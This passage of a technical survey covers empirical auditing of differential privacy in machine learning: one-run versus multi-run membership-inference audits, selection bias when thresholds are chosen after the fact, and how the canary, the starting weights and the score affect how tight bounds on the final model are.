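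Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, prefer this Gaussian route because it gives tighter bounds. Modi and colleagues call it a heuristic whenever the true curve is not Gaussian. They prove with counterexamples that randomly sampling batches and hiding the intermediate models, both ordinary features of private training, can break the Gaussian shape. A central limit theorem shows that the curve approaches a Gaussian over many private steps, but its proof assumes that the attacker sees every step. Both features are normally present when an auditor applies the loss score to a published classifier. A Gaussian bound from such an audit is therefore an estimate that depends on an unproved assumption, while the direct formula needs no assumption about shape.

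### Counting right guesses in a one-run audit

Clopper–Pearson bounds need independent trials, so they do not apply to canaries that share a model. Steinke and colleagues bound the number of right guesses instead. Let m be the number of canaries and r = k₊ + k₋ the number of guesses. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then for every v

P[at least v right guesses] ≤ P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] + mδα.

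The binomial term is the probability of getting at least v heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The factor α is at most 2 and usually much smaller. When δ = 0, the theorem cannot be improved, because randomised response, a procedure that reports each coin correctly with that same probability, reaches the bound.

The proof for δ = 0 applies Bayes' rule to one canary at a time.

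1. Before anyone sees the model, the canary's coin is heads or tails with equal probability.
2. Fix the auditor's full list of guesses and the coins of all earlier canaries. Differential privacy says that this list is at most e^ε times as likely under one value of the current coin as under the other.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin matches the guess is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).
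4. This limit holds whatever the earlier coins were, so adding the canaries one by one gives a total that tends to be no larger than the binomial count.

The proof does not require independent scores, so the limit applies to each guess even if the scores are strongly correlated, as losses from one network are likely to be.

A positive δ allows rare outputs that reveal a coin completely. Steinke and colleagues show that the expected number of coins exposed this way is at most 2mδ. They derive the extra term from the distribution of exposures that would help the auditor most.

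To get a bound, the auditor sets v to the observed number of correct guesses and finds the largest ε at which the right-hand side is at most 5%. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) also defines a point estimate that does not account for chance, the log odds of the accuracy, ln(v/(r − v)). The two compare as follows when δ = 0.

| Right guesses | Point estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
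|---|---|---|
| 58 of 100 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 2.17 |
| 100 of 100 | unlimited | 3.49 |
| 750 of 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

For 75 right guesses out of 100, the point estimate is ln 3 = 1.10. A model with ε = 0.70 allows an accuracy of at most 66.8% per guess, and at that accuracy an auditor would still get 75 or more right about 5% of the time. Any smaller ε makes the result less likely than that, so the audit rules out values below 0.70. For 100 out of 100, solving p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the accuracy per guess, gives p = 97.0% and ε = 3.49. To show that ε is at least 8, an auditor would need about 8,900 guesses, all correct.

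The δ term depends on the total number of canaries, including those the auditor abstains on. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 canaries, 100 correct guesses out of 100 give a bound of 3.47. With 10,000 canaries, the same guesses give about 3.2.

### Why the extremes of the score matter most

Steinke and colleagues illustrate the benefit of abstaining with an idealised audit of 100,000 canaries. Each member's score comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and each non-member's score from one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The true ε for this mechanism is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

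An auditor who guessed on every canary would be right 69% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to ε = 0.81, and adding more canaries could not raise the bound much above that. The best lower bound on ε, 2.675, came from guessing only on the 1,510 canaries with scores beyond about ±5.4. Of those guesses, 1,439 (95%) were right.

In this example the log odds of membership equal half the score. A canary with a score of 0 is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, and one with a score of 6 is a member with probability 95%. Differential privacy limits how much even the most revealing outcome can disclose, so a score that is useless for most canaries can still support a high lower bound on ε if its extreme values are reliable. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a score's value in an audit.

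Abstaining too often also weakens the audit, since even four right guesses out of four support no positive bound on ε at 95% confidence. Keinan and colleagues show how this can defeat a one-run audit, using a procedure called Name and Shame that publishes one randomly chosen training example, a complete loss of privacy for that example. The auditor can make one guess with certainty but knows nothing about any other canary, and one right guess is too few to support a positive bound. A multi-run audit with the right pair of datasets can approach the true ε of any algorithm, given enough runs. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit cannot do this for some algorithms, even with the best possible guesses.

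The more informative end of the loss ranking depends on the canaries. For ordinary images, it is often the high-loss end, which points to non-members. An image with a deliberately wrong label should have a high loss unless the model has trained on it, so an unusually low loss is the reliable sign of membership. The theorem lets the auditor choose k₊ and k₋ separately to suit either case.

In the idealised audit, even the best number of guesses gave a lower bound of 2.675 when the true ε was 4.38. Some of this remaining gap comes from δ, and Steinke and colleagues trace much of that to algorithms that the theorem has to cover but that no one would use. Such an algorithm behaves normally in 95% of runs and concentrates all its δ failures in the other 5%, so that many guesses become right at once. In those runs, δ counts m/(0.05 · r) times over, or about 1,300 times in an audit with 1,500 guesses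 on 100,000 canaries. Real training is unlikely to fail in this way, but the theorem does not exclude it.

### Guessing which canary went in

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) reduces this loss by testing a whole trade-off curve at once. A single pair (ε, δ) approximates the curve with a straight line that touches it at one point and overstates the attacker's power everywhere else. The auditor lists candidate curves, usually those of Gaussian mechanisms with different amounts of noise, and checks which ones are inconsistent with the guesses.

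The test works by contradiction. It starts by assuming that the auditor had at least a 5% chance of making c or more right guesses under the candidate curve. Given the curve, this implies a minimum probability for c − 1 or more right guesses, which implies a minimum for c − 2 or more, and so on down to zero. If the probabilities add up to more than 1, the assumption is false, and the test rejects the curve because the observed success was too unlikely under it. The empirical ε comes from the most private curve that the test does not reject.

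In another version of the method, the auditor prepares sets of k canaries, the trainer includes one canary from each set, and the auditor either guesses which one was included or abstains. A random guess is less likely to be right when the sets are larger, so each correct guess is stronger evidence and the audit needs fewer of them.

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the two analyses on simple Gaussian mechanisms, using the in-or-out game for both. They set the number of correct guesses to its expected value for the best possible attacker, so chance did not affect the comparison.

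| Standard deviation of the noise | Canaries | True ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The gain is largest when ε is high. Applying the older theorem at 60 values of δ and combining the results barely helped, raising the bound from 4.99 to 5.01 in one case. With more canaries, the older bound eventually got worse because of its δ term, while the new one kept improving. These mechanisms are Gaussian, but for a final model whose intermediate states stay hidden, the choice of candidate curves is again an assumption, which Mahloujifar and colleagues say may not be provable.

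Boglioni and colleagues use the version with sets of two, in which the auditor guesses only on the pairs with the largest score gaps. With 1,000 canaries there are 500 pairs, so the auditor makes at most 500 guesses.

Replacing the loss with the logit can change which pairs have the largest gaps. The two scores almost coincide when the label's probability is small and differ most when it is near 1, so switching should matter little for mislabelled canaries that the model has barely learned, and more for ordinary images that it classifies confidently. Either scale is valid if the auditor chooses it before checking any guesses. Pairing doesn't make the two images equally hard, so a large gap can still mean only that one image is easier. In Boglioni and colleagues' audits with ordinary and mislabelled images, neither one-run method was clearly better.

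### Choosing the best result after seeing the answers

All of these bounds assume that the auditor fixed the threshold, or the number of guesses, without looking at which guesses were right. Many auditors instead try a range of values and report the highest bound. Steinke and colleagues did so, and in their conference paper they call the effect on the confidence level a "minor issue". Modi and colleagues point out that *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* also did this while conceding that it was not technically valid.

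Each bound has some chance of being too high by luck, and picking the maximum favours the lucky ones. One defence of taking the maximum is that every point on a Gaussian trade-off curve gives the same μ, so the choice of threshold should not matter. Dorseuil and colleagues answer that this is true only of the exact curve. The measured curve has sampling noise, and the maximum selects the threshold where that noise raised the estimate most.

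They measured how often the error occurs by simulating multi-run audits in which the true parameter, μ, was known. Non-member scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and member scores from one with mean μ. They ran 10,000 audits in each setting and counted how often the reported 95% bound was above the true value, which should happen in at most 5% of audits. With μ = 2 and the best threshold chosen after seeing the scores, it happened in 1.8% of audits with 100 samples per group, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. Larger audits made the error more frequent, although their bounds were closer to the true value. A threshold fixed in advance gave a bound that was too high in less than 0.3% of audits in every setting.

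Dorseuil and colleagues then reproduced six published audits and recalculated their bounds. Only one had chosen its threshold validly, though three of the other five papers acknowledged the problem. The table below gives the results for the two one-run audits, which both used CIFAR-10, 5,000 gradient canaries and access to every training step. K-fold is one of the valid methods, and the last column gives the highest result from any valid method.

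| Analysis | Theoretical ε | Best number of guesses, uncorrected | K-fold | Highest valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| | 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | 4 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| | 2 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| | 4 | 2.69 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| | 8 | 5.18 | 4.10 | 4.39 |

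The corrections lowered the bounds by between 13% and 34%, and the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues still gave the higher bounds. The corrections did not cover the one-run audits that use the final model's loss, so the size of the reduction there is unknown. It may well be larger, since the relative reduction grew as the bounds shrank.

One recalculated audit, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, uses only the final model and scores a canary by its loss. It trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without, starting from weights chosen to maximize the leak.

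| Theoretical ε | Best threshold, uncorrected | K-fold | Highest valid bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −74% |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 1.01 | −34% |
| 4 | 3.47 | 2.73 | 2.74 | −21% |
| 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | 8.06 | −12% |

The drop was smaller for an audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, which plants gradients and reads the canary's coordinate from the final weights. Its bound fell from 0.72 to 0.49 at a theoretical ε of 1, and from 20.02 to 18.94 (5%) at ε = 24. The largest drop, 93%, was in the white-box audit from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where the bound at ε = 1 fell from 0.54 to 0.04. A more efficient method raised the bound of the one valid audit, a loss-based black-box attack by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, from 0.15 to 0.20 at ε = 1 and from 0.94 to 1.10 at ε = 8.

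These percentages overstate the bias somewhat, because part of each drop comes from the valid methods being cautious. In the simulations, their bounds were too high in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The last column in both tables errs slightly in the other direction, because taking the best of several valid methods is also a form of selection.

### Valid ways to choose

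Dorseuil and colleagues compare several remedies. The simplest is to fix the threshold or number of guesses before the audit, which wastes nothing, but the value may be poor. The others use the data to choose it.

- **Holdout.** The auditor picks the threshold on one part of the scores and computes the bound on the rest. In a one-run audit, the auditor reveals the coins for a random half of the canaries, uses them to choose the number of guesses, and then guesses on the other half. The coins are independent, so the revealed half tells the auditor nothing directly about the rest.
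- **Union bound.** The auditor lists the candidate values in advance and divides the 5% error allowance among them. With ten candidates, each bound has to hold at 99.5% confidence, which lowers the result for 75 right guesses out of 100 from 0.70 to 0.50.
- **The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality.** This gives one margin that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 models per group the margin is 4.3 percentage points on each error rate, which is far too wide at very low false positive rates. It also requires independent scores, so it cannot be used in a one-run audit.
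- **K-fold.** The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses the threshold on one part and computes a bound on the other four, and repeats this for each part. Each of the five bounds has to hold at 99% confidence, and the auditor reports the largest.

No method was best in every experiment, but K-fold always came first or second, and Dorseuil and colleagues suggest it as the default. In their own audits of DP-SGD, Modi and colleagues found that ensuring validity loosened the bounds more. Holding out data often made the bounds three to ten times looser, and the union bound often reduced the lower bound on ε to almost zero.

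An extended version of the one-run theorem, by Steinke and colleagues, allows the number of guesses to depend on the model, so the auditor could use a rule such as "guess 'in' on every canary with a loss below 0.1" and accept however many guesses result. The rule still can't depend on the coins. The auditor therefore can't try several numbers of guesses and keep the one with the highest bound, because comparing the bounds requires knowing which guesses were right.

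*Let's Ask Gauss* does not use a threshold. It fits one normal distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then derives the bound from the two distributions. This is reasonable for a white-box score that sums contributions from many training steps, since such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The final model's loss is not such a sum, so this argument does not apply to it.

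An auditor who tries several scores, such as the loss, the margin, the entropy and a calibrated score, and reports the highest ε makes the same error as one who searches over thresholds. Suppose the auditor calculates ten unrelated scores for the same canaries from a model that leaks nothing. Each has up to a 5% chance of producing a positive bound, so the chance that at least one does can be close to 40%. The auditor can avoid this error by choosing the score on separate canaries or separate models, or by dividing the error allowance among the candidates. The loss, the label probability and the logit count as one candidate in the ordinary one-run audit, because they always lead to the same guesses, but as three in the paired audit.

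## How tight are loss-based audits when only the final model is visible?

Loss-based audits of a final model usually give bounds well below the theoretical ε, but the gap varies widely. On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 10, auditors who scored a canary by the final model's loss have reported bounds from 0.47 to 9.33. The differences came mostly from the canary they planted, the initial weights, and how much of the network they trained.

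### One training run

When Steinke and colleagues introduced the one-run audit in 2023, they tested it with both white-box and black-box access. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 randomised canaries in a dataset of 50,000. The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly, to 76% at ε = 8 from 78% without them. For the white-box audit, they used Dirac canaries and the inner-product score.

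| Theoretical ε | White-box empirical ε | Share of theoretical ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 44% |

These bounds come from the best number of guesses, so valid bounds would be somewhat lower. In separate white-box experiments, adding canaries tightened the bound, with diminishing returns. Adding ordinary training examples made no visible difference, and neither did spreading the same privacy budget over 1,000 steps instead of one.

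In their black-box audit, Steinke and colleagues planted images as canaries and scored them by loss. The bounds were much looser than in the white-box audit. When every training image was a canary, going from 500 to 1,000 to 10,000 canaries did not steadily tighten them. With only 500 canaries, even perfect guessing certifies no more than ε = 5.1. With many canaries, Steinke and colleagues suggest, the network lacks the capacity to memorise them all. Adding 1,000 or 10,000 other images to the training set loosened the black-box bounds considerably, although extra images had not affected the white-box ones.

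They suggested that the theoretical ε may overstate the privacy leakage when the auditor sees only the final model, or that the black-box attacks may be weak. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, because the white-box and black-box audits differed in the score, the type of canary and the auditor's view of training.

### Many runs from ordinary starting weights

If the bounds were loose mainly because the audit used a single run, multi-run audits of the final model should give bounds close to the theoretical ε.

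When only the final model is visible, loss-based audits often give estimates far below the theoretical ε. Annamalai and De Cristofaro, in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), cite earlier black-box audits with empirical ε estimates of about 2 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, both at a theoretical ε of 8. Modi and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026. For each canary, they trained 200 models with it and 200 without it at ε = 10, all from the same random starting weights, and thresholded the final loss. They used small convolutional networks that reached about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST.

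| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training image with a random wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image with small pixel changes chosen to make a model predict the wrong class | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image built along the direction in which the training data vary least (ClipBKD) | 2.93 | 3.46 |

These figures are generous because Modi and colleagues chose the best threshold afterwards and converted through the Gaussian curve. Even so, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 image yields less than 5% of the theoretical ε. Training more models would probably not help much, since the bound barely improved when Modi and colleagues repeated an MNIST audit with 1,000 models.

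### Worst-case starting weights

Annamalai and De Cristofaro changed the model's starting weights instead of the score. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, even ones chosen by an adversary, so an auditor may choose them too. They trained a network without privacy on half of each dataset, adding CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10, and then ran DP-SGD on the other half from the resulting weights. For comparison, they ran the same audit from one fixed set of random weights.

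The canary was a blank image, and the score was the final model's loss on it. Each audit used 100 models trained with the canary and 100 trained without it. The table gives the average empirical ε over five repetitions.

| Theoretical ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, worst-case start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
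| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, the new starting weights raised the bound sevenfold, with the score, access and number of models unchanged.

Pre-training makes the audit tighter because it shortens the other images' gradients. At random weights the network fits nothing, so almost every image's gradient exceeds the clipping threshold and is clipped to the same length. In the first step on MNIST, the average clipped length was 1.00, the maximum, so the canary was one full-length gradient among 30,000. A pre-trained network already fits ordinary digits, so their gradients are short and move the weights less. The canary, a blank image, resembles nothing the network has learned, so its gradient stays long and its effect on the weights is easier to detect. After five epochs of pre-training (five passes through the data), the average length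 had fallen to 0.51 and the empirical ε had risen from 3.41 to 6.48.

A smaller training set also makes the audit tighter. With 1,000 training images, the audit reached 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, the most often quoted figures. With 100 images, it reached 7.41 and 7.01. A high clipping threshold makes auditing harder because the noise grows with the threshold but an image's natural gradient does not. At a threshold of 10, the bounds were looser and the models less accurate.

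These audit results are less certain than they look. With 100 models per group, the direct formula cannot certify more than ε = 3.28 even if the attack makes no errors, so every higher figure depends on the Gaussian conversion. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold using the same losses they used to compute the bound. The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 models trained from random weights reached only 54% accuracy at ε = 10. At ε = 1 the audits detected almost no privacy leakage, which Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute to the small number of models.

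They came closest to the theoretical value when they trained only the last layer of a large network pretrained on ImageNet. With a ClipBKD canary and 1,000 models, they obtained 0.67, 1.62, 3.64 and 9.33 at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10. Starting that layer from random weights gave almost the same result at ε = 10, 9.19. (The paper's introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for this comparison.) Training one layer on fixed features is a much simpler problem, and ClipBKD places the canary in a direction that the other images hardly use, so little else disturbs the trace it leaves in the weights.

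Some individual repetitions gave estimates above the theoretical ε, such as 1.37 at ε = 1. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to sampling variation. With a valid choice of threshold, the ε = 10 figure would probably be closer to 8, which is still the tightest loss-based result on a final image classifier among those discussed here.

### What theory says about hidden steps

All of these audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro used full-batch training, in which every step uses every image. This matters because the benefit of hiding the intermediate models depends on how the trainer draws batches and on the shape of the loss.

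The clearest theoretical results are for convex losses, which have no separate local minima. Suppose that two training runs are identical except that one included the canary in an early step, so their weights differ slightly. If the loss is w²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each later gradient step multiplies that difference by 0.9. After 50 steps only 0.5% of it remains, while every step has added fresh noise. The final weights therefore contain very little information about the early step, and an auditor who saw the weights straight after that step would have had a much better chance of detecting the canary.

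For any convex, smooth loss, a gradient step with a small enough learning rate never moves two sets of weights further apart, so later noise keeps hiding the difference between them. Under suitable conditions, this effect, called privacy amplification by iteration, gives a bound on ε that levels off as training continues, whereas the bound from standard accounting grows with every step.

Neural network losses are not convex, and where the loss curves downward, a gradient step can widen a small difference between two sets of weights. Some results cover non-convex losses, but they require the trainer to confine the weights to a bounded region or shrink them strongly at each step. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, call these assumptions unrealistic for large networks.

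Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite a proof that, for general non-convex losses, the standard accounting is tight even when the auditor sees only the final model and the trainer samples batches at random. A theorem could therefore improve on the standard ε only if it covered a narrower class of losses, perhaps those of ordinary image classifiers.

### Planted gradients, final weights only

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot looked for the strongest attack on a final model by having the auditor choose the canary's gradient for every training step in advance, instead of using an image. The privacy accounting covers any gradient up to the clipping length, but a real image's gradient changes length during training and is often shorter than that. The auditor knows the starting weights, the dataset and the batches, but not the intermediate models. The score is the canary's effect on the final weights rather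 than the loss.

The best gradient is a Dirac canary, which puts the full clipping length on a single coordinate. If the auditor inserts it at all T steps, that coordinate of the final weights differs between members and non-members by √T/σ standard deviations. Seeing every intermediate model would not help the auditor, because adding up a constant signal loses no information. With this canary, the empirical ε matched the theoretical value, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. Almost any coordinate worked in large networks, but the auditor had to choose it carefully in small ones.

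When the auditor could insert the gradient only at some steps, the attack still beat image canaries by a wide margin but no longer reached the theoretical ε, partly because the auditor cannot influence the real images' gradients between insertions. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot therefore let the auditor design the loss function as well. This attack matched the theory again when batches were large relative to the noise variance, but a gap remained when batches were small. They take this gap as strong evidence that hiding the intermediate steps protects privacy for non-convex losses, though less than for convex ones.

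Both of the 2023 explanations therefore have some support. The earlier attacks could have been stronger, and in the small-batch case the theoretical ε probably overstates what a final model reveals.

### A rough estimate for the final model

If the proven ε for a final model is too high and the audited ε is too low, an estimate between them would be useful. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) obtains one by treating each example's loss as if it were a linear function of the weights.

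1. The gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere, so the canary makes an identical contribution whenever it is in the batch.
2. The final weights are then the starting weights plus a sum of fixed gradients and noise. Only the direction of the canary's gradient matters, and the other examples cancel out of the comparison.
3. With sampling probability q, T steps and a clipping length of 1, a model trained without the canary gives a draw from N(0, σ²T) in that direction. A model trained with it gives the same noise plus the number of times the canary was sampled, which follows a Binomial(T, q) distribution.
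4. The estimated ε is the smallest one that is consistent with these two distributions at the chosen δ.

An example with q = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and T = 100 shows why this estimate can be much lower than the standard ε. In a step that includes the canary, its contribution of 1 is twice the standard deviation of that step's noise, so an auditor who saw the step would have a fair chance of noticing it. Over the whole run, the canary appears once on average and the total noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the canary shifts the final weights by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With full batches, the canary appears in every step, and the sum of the steps gives an auditor as much information as the separate steps would. This fits the near-tight results of Annamalai and De Cristofaro, who trained only with full batches.

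Leakage can exceed the estimate. Steinke, Nasr and their co-authors constructed cases where it does, such as a dataset engineered so that the final weights encode the entire history of training. They consider these cases artificial, and none of their audits under realistic conditions exceeded the estimate.

For those audits they trained 512 Wide ResNets with each canary and 512 without it, using a recipe that reaches 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They compared two ways of attacking the final model:

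- **Planted gradient.** The score was the inner product of the final weights with the canary's gradient. When the other training examples were real images, the bounds fell far below the estimate. When all other gradients were zero, a set-up cheap enough to run 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without, the bounds came close to it except for very short training runs.
- **Planted image.** The score was the final model's loss on the image. With real images in the rest of the training set, this gave tighter bounds than the planted gradient. Replacing the other images with blank ones tightened them further.

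Of the comparisons discussed here, this is the most favourable to the loss score, which beat a method that reads the weights directly. *The Last Iterate Advantage* explains that the loss attack never depended on the intermediate steps, so hiding them did not weaken it.

The result seems to conflict with that of Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, whose planted gradients did better than image canaries. A difference in set-up may partly explain this, since their auditor knows which images are in each batch, whereas the audits in *The Last Iterate Advantage* leave the canary's participation random.

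The same paper reports results for Gemma 2, a Google language model fine-tuned on chat data with batches of 2,048. The standard ε was 8, the linear estimate was 6.0 and the audit returned 2.1. If the estimate is right, hiding the steps explains about a third of the difference between 8 and 2.1, and the weakness of the attack explains the rest. This is only one setting, and the model is not an image classifier.

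### More information from the same losses

Most of the multi-run audits above reduce each loss to one bit, whether it lies above or below a threshold. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the whole distribution of losses. They audit Rényi differential privacy, a variant that many privacy accountants use internally. In place of the worst-case ratio between the two output distributions P and Q, it limits an average:

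D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] ≤ ε_α.

The order α is greater than 1. The higher it is, the more weight falls on rare outcomes with a large likelihood ratio.

Kim and colleagues collected 500 final losses on a blank canary from models trained with it and 500 from models trained without it. They then trained a small neural network to find the function of the loss that best separates the two groups, which estimates D_α from below. Following Annamalai and De Cristofaro, they used worst-case starting weights and full batches. They compared their estimates with results from that earlier work's threshold audit, converted to the same scale. Their experiments included CIFAR-10.

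| Theoretical ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Theoretical ε_α, α = 1.25 | Threshold | Neural estimate | Theoretical ε_α, α = 2 | Threshold | Neural estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 4.4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 17.9 | 6.25 | 4.13 | 4.58 | 10.0 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

At order 1.25 and a theoretical ε of 10, the neural estimate reaches 90% of the theoretical value, compared with 62% for the threshold method. On MNIST, the figures are 90% and 50%. The improvement is largest at low ε, where threshold audits tend to detect no leakage.

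At order 2, the neural estimate rises only from 2.25 to 2.75 while the theoretical value rises from 4 to 10, and the threshold method does much better. The average in the formula at this order depends on rare, extreme losses that a sample of 500 seldom contains. Kim and colleagues restricted their experiments to orders of at most 2 because the estimator becomes inaccurate at higher orders.

The table contains averages over repeated estimates, not bounds at 95% confidence. For a simpler version of the estimator, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound at that confidence level that subtracts ln(1/0.05)/(α − 1). The subtraction is 12.0 at order 1.25 and 3.0 at order 2, more than any neural estimate in either column. They also derive a confidence interval for the neural estimator, but its width grows exponentially with the largest value the network may output. The results show that the final losses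 contain more information than a threshold extracts, but they do not yet certify a tighter ε.

Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Black Box Differential Privacy Auditing Using Total Variation Distance*, applied a similar idea to a single run. They took 2,000 ordinary images rather than special canaries, trained on half of them, and scored each image by how much its loss fell between the starting model and the final one. They put the scores of members and non-members into separate histograms and measured the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bins. They then reported the ε of the Gaussian mechanism with the same distance.

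In all of Koskela and Mohammadi's experiments, on MNIST and on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, their histogram method gave considerably higher estimates than the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues. The comparison favours the histogram method in two ways. The version of the one-run method that Koskela and Mohammadi describe splits the scores at the median and guesses on every image, so it loses the benefit of abstaining. The histogram method also treats the scores as independent and has no confidence interval, as they acknowledge.

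Histograms of two finite samples differ by chance even when the underlying distributions are identical. If 1,000 member scores and 1,000 non-member scores came from the same normal distribution, the method would report a distance of about 0.07, which converts to ε ≈ 0.6 even though the model leaks nothing. This bias hardly matters in the paper's graphs, where most values of ε are above 10, but it would be serious at ε = 1.

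### How much of the gap belongs to the score, the access and the single run?

The comparisons that change one thing at a time, or nearly so, line up as follows.

| What the auditor changed | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One run to many runs | Every step visible, planted gradients, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 3.5 to nearly the theoretical value |
| Mislabelled image to ClipBKD image | Final loss, 400 models per canary, CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | 0.47 to 2.93 |
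| Random to worst-case starting weights | Final loss, 200 models, full batches, CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | 0.69 to 4.96 |
| Threshold to neural estimate | Final losses, full batches, CIFAR-10, ε = 10, order 1.25 | 62% to 90% of the theoretical value |
| Planted gradient to image scored by loss | Final model, real training images, CIFAR-10 | Tighter with the loss |

When the auditor sees every training step, using a single run clearly weakens the audit, giving a bound of less than half the theoretical ε of 8. Some of that shortfall comes from the analysis rather than the single run, since Mahloujifar and colleagues obtained higher bounds on the same kind of audit. For a final model scored by its loss, the effect of using a single run is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments tested the same set-up with both one run and many. It cannot be the main cause of the gap there, however, because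 audits with hundreds of models and ordinary starting weights still gave bounds between 0.47 and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10.

With full batches, hiding the intermediate training steps may not add any privacy, and auditors have come close to the theoretical ε from the final model alone. With small random batches, the linear estimate and the results of Cebere, Bellet and Papernot suggest that the final model leaks less than the accounting assumes. If so, no audit of the final model could reach the theoretical ε in that setting, whatever score it used.

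The loss score accounts for less of the gap than the 2023 results suggested. Audits that used it gave both 0.69 and 4.96 on the same dataset with the same network design, so it can reveal a large leak when the canary strongly affects the final model. The results of Kim and colleagues indicate that applying a threshold to the score discards some information. The canary and the training conditions account for more of the gap. When training starts from random weights, an ordinary image among thousands of others often affects the final model too little for the loss to reveal it. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether any black-box audit can be tight for a classifier trained on realistic data with randomly sampled batches.

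## Does adjusting the loss for each image's difficulty tighten the bound?

In a one-run audit, a canary's raw loss depends on both its membership and the image's difficulty, so ranking canaries by raw loss mixes the two. The term τ(z) in the optimal test corrects for difficulty, but the auditor has to estimate it for each image.

A simple model shows how much the mixing can loosen the bound. Suppose a canary's score across training runs follows N(μ, 1) when the canary is a non-member and N(μ + 1, 1) when it is a member. The value of μ depends on the image and varies across canaries with standard deviation 2.

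An auditor who knew μ could subtract it, which would leave the two groups one standard deviation apart. The raw scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, so the groups are 1/2.24 = 0.45 standard deviations apart. In practice, the auditor has to estimate μ from reference models. If their scores on left-out images vary as much as the audited model's, subtracting the average score from k reference models leaves a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/k).

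| Score | Separation | Accuracy, guessing on every canary | Implied ε | Accuracy on the top 1% and bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.45 | 59% | 0.36 | 77% |
| Minus one reference model | 0.71 | 64% | 0.57 | 88% |
| Minus the average of ten | 0.95 | 68% | 0.77 | 94% |
| Minus the true μ | 1.00 | 69% | 0.81 | 95% |

The implied ε is the log odds of the accuracy in the third column, with no allowance for chance. The last column matters more for an audit with abstention, because very easy and very hard images cluster at the two ends of the raw ranking, where the auditor guesses.

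In this example, subtracting one reference model's score removes the variance of 4 due to difficulty and adds a variance of 1 from that model's own training run. If difficulty varied across canaries with a standard deviation below 1, the subtraction would add more noise than it removed.

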